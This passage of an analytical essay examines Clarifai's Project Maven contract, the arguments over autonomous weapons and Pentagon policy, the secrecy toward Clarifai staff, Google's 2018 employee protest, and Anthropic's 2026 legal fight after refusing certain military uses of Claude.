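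Zeiler made a similar argument about face recognition later in 2019. He told The New York Times, in an article partly about how Clarifai had obtained its training photos, that people needed to have "some level of trust" that companies like his would use powerful technology well. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Zeiler had asked a founder of the dating site for data in 2014 and received nearly three million photos without the users' knowledge. The Federal Trade Commission settled with OkCupid in March 2026 and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and Clarifai deleted the photos that spring. Even so, the episode weakens the case for relying on trust, particularly as Poulson found that Clarifai had also supplied face recognition under Maven contracts.

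### O'Sullivan's case against autonomous weapons

In the ACLU essay, O'Sullivan gives several reasons for opposing autonomous weapons. Some are stronger than others, and most apply much less to software that only labels video for an analyst.

She first argues that detectors make mistakes, and that on a weapon a mistake can kill someone. Even a correct detection shows only that there is a person in the picture, not whether, say, insurgents forced that person to help them. One reply is that people make terrible mistakes too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes one he made in August 2009, while leading a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted enemy radio traffic all pointed to the same conclusion, so he authorized his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

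Ramos thinks that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he does not want it making the decision in close combat, where so much depends on judging intent. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. His experience therefore supports Maven as it was in 2018 more than it supports the weapons Zeiler expected to follow. O'Sullivan told Angwin that she had seen no evidence that machines would be more accurate. She added that a military would send a thousand drones at a time, so a small gain in accuracy could still mean more accidents.

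Her objection about hacking is weaker. She writes that any drone that can receive a shutdown command is open to attack, and that an enemy might turn a whole swarm against its owners. But a remotely piloted drone has the same weakness and depends far more on its radio link. The Pentagon also takes the risk seriously. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2012 that the original directive listed coding errors and enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure. Senator Ruben Gallego, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), says the rules require weapons to resist manipulation, allow termination and operate within geographic limits. Her point still holds for scale, because thousands of drones running the same software may share one flaw.

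Engineers often cannot explain why a neural network produced a particular result, and O'Sullivan thinks that having no answer to "Why did you kill that person?" is unacceptable. A defender could reply that the law needs someone to hold responsible, not an explanation, and that the commander who launched the weapon is that person. This argument works when the commander chose the target, but less well otherwise. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a particular tank formation. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, so the drones search for them one by one. If the drones then hit an unlawful target, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original one is responsible. With software like the early Maven's, an analyst can look at the same video frame and disagree with the software's result.

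O'Sullivan also fears escalation. She argues that a government that risks no soldiers will find it easier to start killing, and that distance makes it psychologically easier for the people who give the orders. (She supports this with S.L.A. Marshall's claims about how reluctant soldiers were to shoot in the Second World War, which historians have long disputed.) Piloted drones had already removed the pilot from danger, and keeping soldiers safe is a good thing. Autonomy adds to the risk of escalation by letting a military fly more drones than it has pilots. Anduril, for example, advertises teams of cheap drones under "a single human operator". I think this is the strongest of her objections to the weapons themselves, because better software makes the problem worse.

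Her last argument is that "there is absolutely no way for a tech worker to tell" whether Maven is only about "counting things", as the Pentagon claimed, or is a targeting system for autonomous drones. She therefore refused to work for any company that took part in Maven or did dual-use research for the Pentagon.

The best reply is that nobody who works on a general technology can rule out every bad use, and anyone who insisted on it could hardly work on computer vision at all. O'Sullivan's rule was narrower and concerned only one customer. She could also learn something by asking, and Zeiler's answer was fairly clear, though even he was only predicting. The Altius shows why nobody writing a detector could do much better, as the military may decide years later whether a person has to approve each attack. The Pentagon has not been eager to help outsiders find out, as the title of DefenseScoop's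 *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) suggests. Both of her guesses about Maven turned out to be wrong, because it became a targeting system, but one in which people still approve the targets.

### What the Pentagon's rules allow

O'Sullivan made a common mistake in 2019 by writing that official policy required a human in the loop for every decision to kill, but had a loophole. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy, Directive 3000.09. The directive allowed autonomous weapons, but unless an exemption applied, anyone in the department who wanted to develop one had to get it through a demanding review by senior officials, which was the normal route to approval that O'Sullivan called a loophole.

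The directive says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither the original directive nor its January 2023 revision makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. American diplomats had told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. This flexibility is reasonable for a military that must both defend ships against missiles and patrol towns, but it also means a supplier cannot learn from the directive whether a person will approve each attack made with its software.

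The rules may now be loosening. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the same order calls for ending government contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A company that asked the Pentagon today for the assurances O'Sullivan wanted could lose its contract.

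Congress has pushed back a little. Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, asking how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if a revision cut testing or human judgment. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*.

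The Pentagon is preparing to use drones much more widely. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is due to begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which need not be autonomous weapons in the sense O'Sullivan feared. In July, Just Security interpreted the directive to mean that the military did not then authorize any fully autonomous offensive weapon. No reports contradicted this, but the Pentagon had not directly confirmed it. There is no public evidence that Zeiler's prediction about Clarifai's technology has come true.

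## What staff were told, and what refusing achieves

Liz O'Sullivan could refuse military work because by January 2019 she knew that Clarifai was doing it. Many of her colleagues did not know about the work when the Maven contract began in 2017, so they could neither agree to it nor turn it down. Zeiler writes in Clarifai's post that the company had been "transparent and accommodating" with the employees on the project.

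An engineer who builds a detector for drone video should know before she starts who the customer is and what it is likely to do with the results, including whether they may help someone choose a target. She doesn't need to see the war plans. She should also be able to decline the work without losing her job.

Zeiler gives few details about what staff were told. He says Clarifai disclosed the project to the company "as a government initiative" once it had finalized the initial contract, a description that doesn't distinguish military from civilian work. He says the people on the project learned "the nature of the work", but he doesn't say when they learned it or whether it included the purpose. An engineer could be accurately told that the work was labeling vehicles in aerial video without learning what the labels were for.

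Zeiler's claim that Maven used Clarifai's ordinary product complicates his defense. If it did, everyone who built that product contributed to Maven, including the people who labeled its training data, not just the ten or so assigned to the project. No company can ask its whole staff to approve every customer, but Clarifai had already treated the military as a special case.

### The earlier discussion about military contracts

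A few years before Maven, Clarifai's workers discussed whether the company should do business with the pornography industry or the military. Three people who knew about the conversation told Bloomberg that Clarifai decided to avoid both. Zeiler acknowledged the early discussions but said he never ruled out working with the military.

Both accounts could be true. Clarifai could decide against military contracts one year without promising to avoid them forever, and Zeiler may never have thought of the decision as permanent. But some people presumably took or kept their jobs believing the company would not take military contracts, and they deserved to be told when that changed. Bloomberg found that some workers resented the company for going ahead without reopening the discussion. Secrecy is a poor excuse, because Zeiler could have asked the staff about military work in general without mentioning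 any contract.

### The closed room

The first people on the project worked in a windowless room with covered glass doors, according to the NPR report that KQED carried. O'Sullivan would walk past and wonder what they were doing. Zeiler told NPR that the contract required secrecy, but that he had briefed everyone he asked to take part and everyone working directly on the project knew what it was about.

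One team member, who asked NPR for anonymity, disagreed, saying that many people in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for. Three former employees told Bloomberg much the same, and said Zeiler had not been so vague about any other contract. Information came out slowly over the following months, and eventually the team got an email that outlined some details and briefly mentioned Project Maven.

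Perhaps Zeiler and his staff disagree mainly about what counts as a briefing. He could have explained the technical task to everyone in good faith and still left several of them unsure how the work would be used. The workers' account has weaknesses too, since the sources are anonymous, most had left the company, and the two news organizations may have spoken to some of the same people. But the email supports their account, because the team would hardly have needed it to learn the project's name and purpose if the first briefing had covered them. Zeiler probably did brief everyone but left out much of what they needed to know.

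The contract's terms are not public, and they may well have barred Zeiler from naming the customer to people outside the team or showing them footage. But he could have told his staff Maven's purpose, since the Pentagon had already published Colonel Cukor's description of it. Zeiler writes in the post that every Clarifai employee had signed a nondisclosure agreement. He seems to offer this as reassurance for customers, but it is also a reason he could have trusted his staff with more information.

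Clarifai deserves credit for moving two of the roughly ten team members to other work when they wanted to leave the project. Zeiler told Bloomberg that one of them had a personal objection to working with the government. But employees could use this option only after working out what the project was, and the financial incentives Zeiler offered the team may have made leaving expensive.

Four former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler's lack of candor had damaged morale, made recruiting harder and undermined trust within the company. At least two people left because they feared that military work would crowd out everything else. One of them did not object to Palantir, which Peter Thiel founded to work with the Pentagon and the CIA, because people who join Palantir know what it does. This person said the culture at Clarifai was "kind of the opposite."

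Zeiler and Sean Alger, the head of Clarifai's government business, said that staff grew more comfortable with Maven as they learned about it. That may be true, as NPR also found plenty of people at the company who were at ease with the project. Alger cited an internal poll with a positive result but gave no figures. The poll is weak evidence without its question, date and number of replies, particularly as some of the unhappiest employees had already left and the rest were answering their employer. The critics had no numbers either, and told Bloomberg that it was hard to say how many others objected to Maven.

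Later in 2018 Clarifai set up a subsidiary in Washington called Neural Net One, with a staff of 11, to handle all its government work, including defense, intelligence, border security and disaster relief. Zeiler said that staffing issues were one reason for letting it operate autonomously. This was a better arrangement because anyone who took a job there would know who the customers were. But it did not reassure employees at the parent company who thought their own work would end up in weapons, as O'Sullivan's resignation a few months later showed.

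### Why protest worked at Google

Google's employees had objected to Maven sooner and in far greater numbers. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported in April that more than 3,100 of them, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. They began the letter with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They wanted Google to leave Maven and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology", and several employees resigned.

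The Google employees who protested got most of what they asked for. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI Principles that, according to Kraus's summary, included a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance.

Clarifai's staff could not have repeated this. The company had roughly a hundred employees, about one-thirtieth the number who signed the Google letter. Google was also a household name, and a revolt there made national news.

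Money mattered more than numbers, though. The $16 million that the Pentagon had allocated to Maven for the year would have been trivial to Google, which had much more to lose if engineers left or stopped applying. Pichai could therefore give up Maven to please his staff. Zeiler would have been giving up his largest customer. Clarifai had raised $40 million in total, and if Amy Liu's figure of $7 million is right, the Maven contract brought in more than a sixth of that amount in half a year.

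In one way, an employee at Clarifai had more power than one at Google. Only about ten people worked on the project, so three or four resignations might have stalled it, and the company had already lost its vice presidents of product, engineering and research. But to use that power, the team needed to know what they were building and discuss it with one another, and the secrecy made both difficult.

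### Whether another supplier makes refusal pointless

Even a successful protest may achieve nothing if someone else takes over the work. Alger made a similar point to Bloomberg about the revolts at other companies. "One of my largest competitors is Google," he said, and he imagined that if Google wanted to back out of a market, this "only increases my chances of success."

Much of what followed supports Zeiler. O'Sullivan wrote in her March 2019 ACLU essay that Microsoft and Amazon were working on Maven, and Kraus writes that they "were happy to take its place" after Google left. Another company also maintained Google's algorithms after the contract ended, until Apple bought that company.

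That last detail also points to a limit of the argument. Software like this needs upkeep, and the Maven team could not just carry on once the firm maintaining it was no longer willing. A refusal changes nothing only if the replacement is as good, as quick and as cheap as the supplier that left. If a replacement delivers an equally good detector six months late, the military goes without it for six months, and if the replacement is worse, the effect lasts longer.

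Google's exit seems to have hurt the Pentagon. The Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* cites internal documents and interviews with senior officials that showed the department "reeling from being spurned by a tech giant". The Maven team member who later blamed Google for ten deaths in Kabul also believed that its resistance had caused a real delay. He may have been wrong about Kabul, but supporters of Maven contradict themselves if they say that Google's refusal was futile and also that it led to deaths.

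If the software would have saved lives, a refusal that delayed it did harm, so showing that refusal has an effect is not enough to justify it. An employee considering refusal has to judge whether Maven does more good than harm, a question Zeiler's main argument does not settle.

A refusal can also change policy. The AI Principles kept Google, one of the world's leading AI companies, out of weapons work, at least officially, for almost seven years, which is a bigger result than the loss of one contract. But protest can also have unwelcome effects on policy. Kraus notes that Maven became exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests not long after the Google controversy. The timing does not prove that the protest caused the exemption, but if it did, employees who wanted more openness about military AI helped to reduce it.

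Some people would refuse even if it changed nothing, because they think a person shouldn't take part in something wrong merely because somebody else is willing to. This view is hard to dismiss, since "someone else will do it" would excuse almost any sale to almost anyone. But it gives a reason to refuse only to those who believe the project is wrong, and Zeiler didn't believe that.

A supplier might also stay to have some influence over how the customer uses its product. This is a respectable argument for working with the Pentagon, and stronger than several in the post, but Zeiler does not make it. To do so, he would have needed to name a condition Clarifai had asked for, and he names none.

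### Google's return and Anthropic's red lines

Google's employees won a promise on weapons and surveillance in 2018, but management could reverse it and did so in 2025. By October 2026 the Pentagon was using Google's models, along with those of OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

Google and the others replaced Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Until early 2026, Claude was one of the only large language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). It reached those networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, and it was part of the Maven Smart System. Anthropic was therefore already a willing military supplier when the dispute began.

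According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. This is close to the limit O'Sullivan had asked Zeiler to accept in 2019, though at Anthropic the management was asking for it.

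Months of negotiation failed. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a national security supply chain risk under two separate laws, a step that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls unprecedented. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result. It sued over both designations, and the courts have disagreed:

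- In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Hegseth's order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly in the middle of an operation.

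Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the second ruling. The company warned in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

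The majority's concern is reasonable up to a point. No commander wants software that might stop working during a battle, and the Pentagon is free to buy from someone else. But that only explains why it would end a contract. After Google left in 2018, the Pentagon tried to win over Silicon Valley. Eight years later, when a company that wanted to stay made a narrower refusal, the Pentagon tried to cut it off from other customers as well.

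The Pentagon also found replacements, much as Alger would have predicted. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the Maven Smart System had moved months earlier. He told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the change had not affected operations.

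Both men had reasons to make the switch sound easy, since Michael speaks for one side of the lawsuit and Sankar sells the platform that the models run on. But the Pentagon finished removing Claude more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to the Spanish news site Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). Even so, that delay is a small effect for a refusal that did Anthropic so much harm, especially since, by Michael's account, the department was already using other models in Maven.

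Smaller companies also benefited. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes generals and investors suddenly calling startups such as Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. Clarifai had been in a similar position when Google left. A startup that needs the Pentagon's money as much as Clarifai did in 2017 is unlikely to begin by setting conditions.

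Michael concluded that the department had made a mistake by relying on a single model. It now uses several and lets people who build applications choose among them. That is sensible purchasing, and it will also make the next company to refuse easier to replace. The president's June 2026 order against AI companies that set limits further discourages refusal.

Anthropic achieved one of its aims, because the Pentagon cannot put Claude in an autonomous weapon if it no longer uses Claude. But Anthropic has not stopped the Pentagon from using another company's model that way. The lawsuit could have a wider effect. If Anthropic wins, a supplier that insists on a red line will risk losing the contract, as Google's management was prepared to do, but not the rest of its business. If Anthropic loses, such a supplier could lose other business too, a risk few companies of Clarifai's size could take.

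### Clarifai's later course

Clarifai itself stayed in defense work. In April 2025 the Air Force Research Laboratory hired it to automate the labeling of objects in full-motion video and reduce the load on human analysts (Clarifai, 2025). That is almost exactly the job Robert Work gave the Maven team in 2017. By then Clarifai was advertising that its platform could run on the military's secure networks, and it no longer kept its government work from its own staff.

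Zeiler left that business in May 2026, when he became senior vice president for research at Nebius, a cloud company. Nebius bought Clarifai's patents on inference (running trained AI models) and licensed its current inference software. The license excluded Clarifai's older computer vision models and all technology, products and commercial arrangements connected with its US government and defense programs.

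Neither company gave a reason for the exclusion. It may be mundane, since Nebius is based in Amsterdam and American defense contracts are awkward for a foreign owner to take on. There is no sign that Zeiler had changed his mind about military work. In Clarifai's *The Next Chapter* (2026), he thanks the employees who are not moving to Nebius, but does not say who will run the defense programs or what will happen to the people who work on them.
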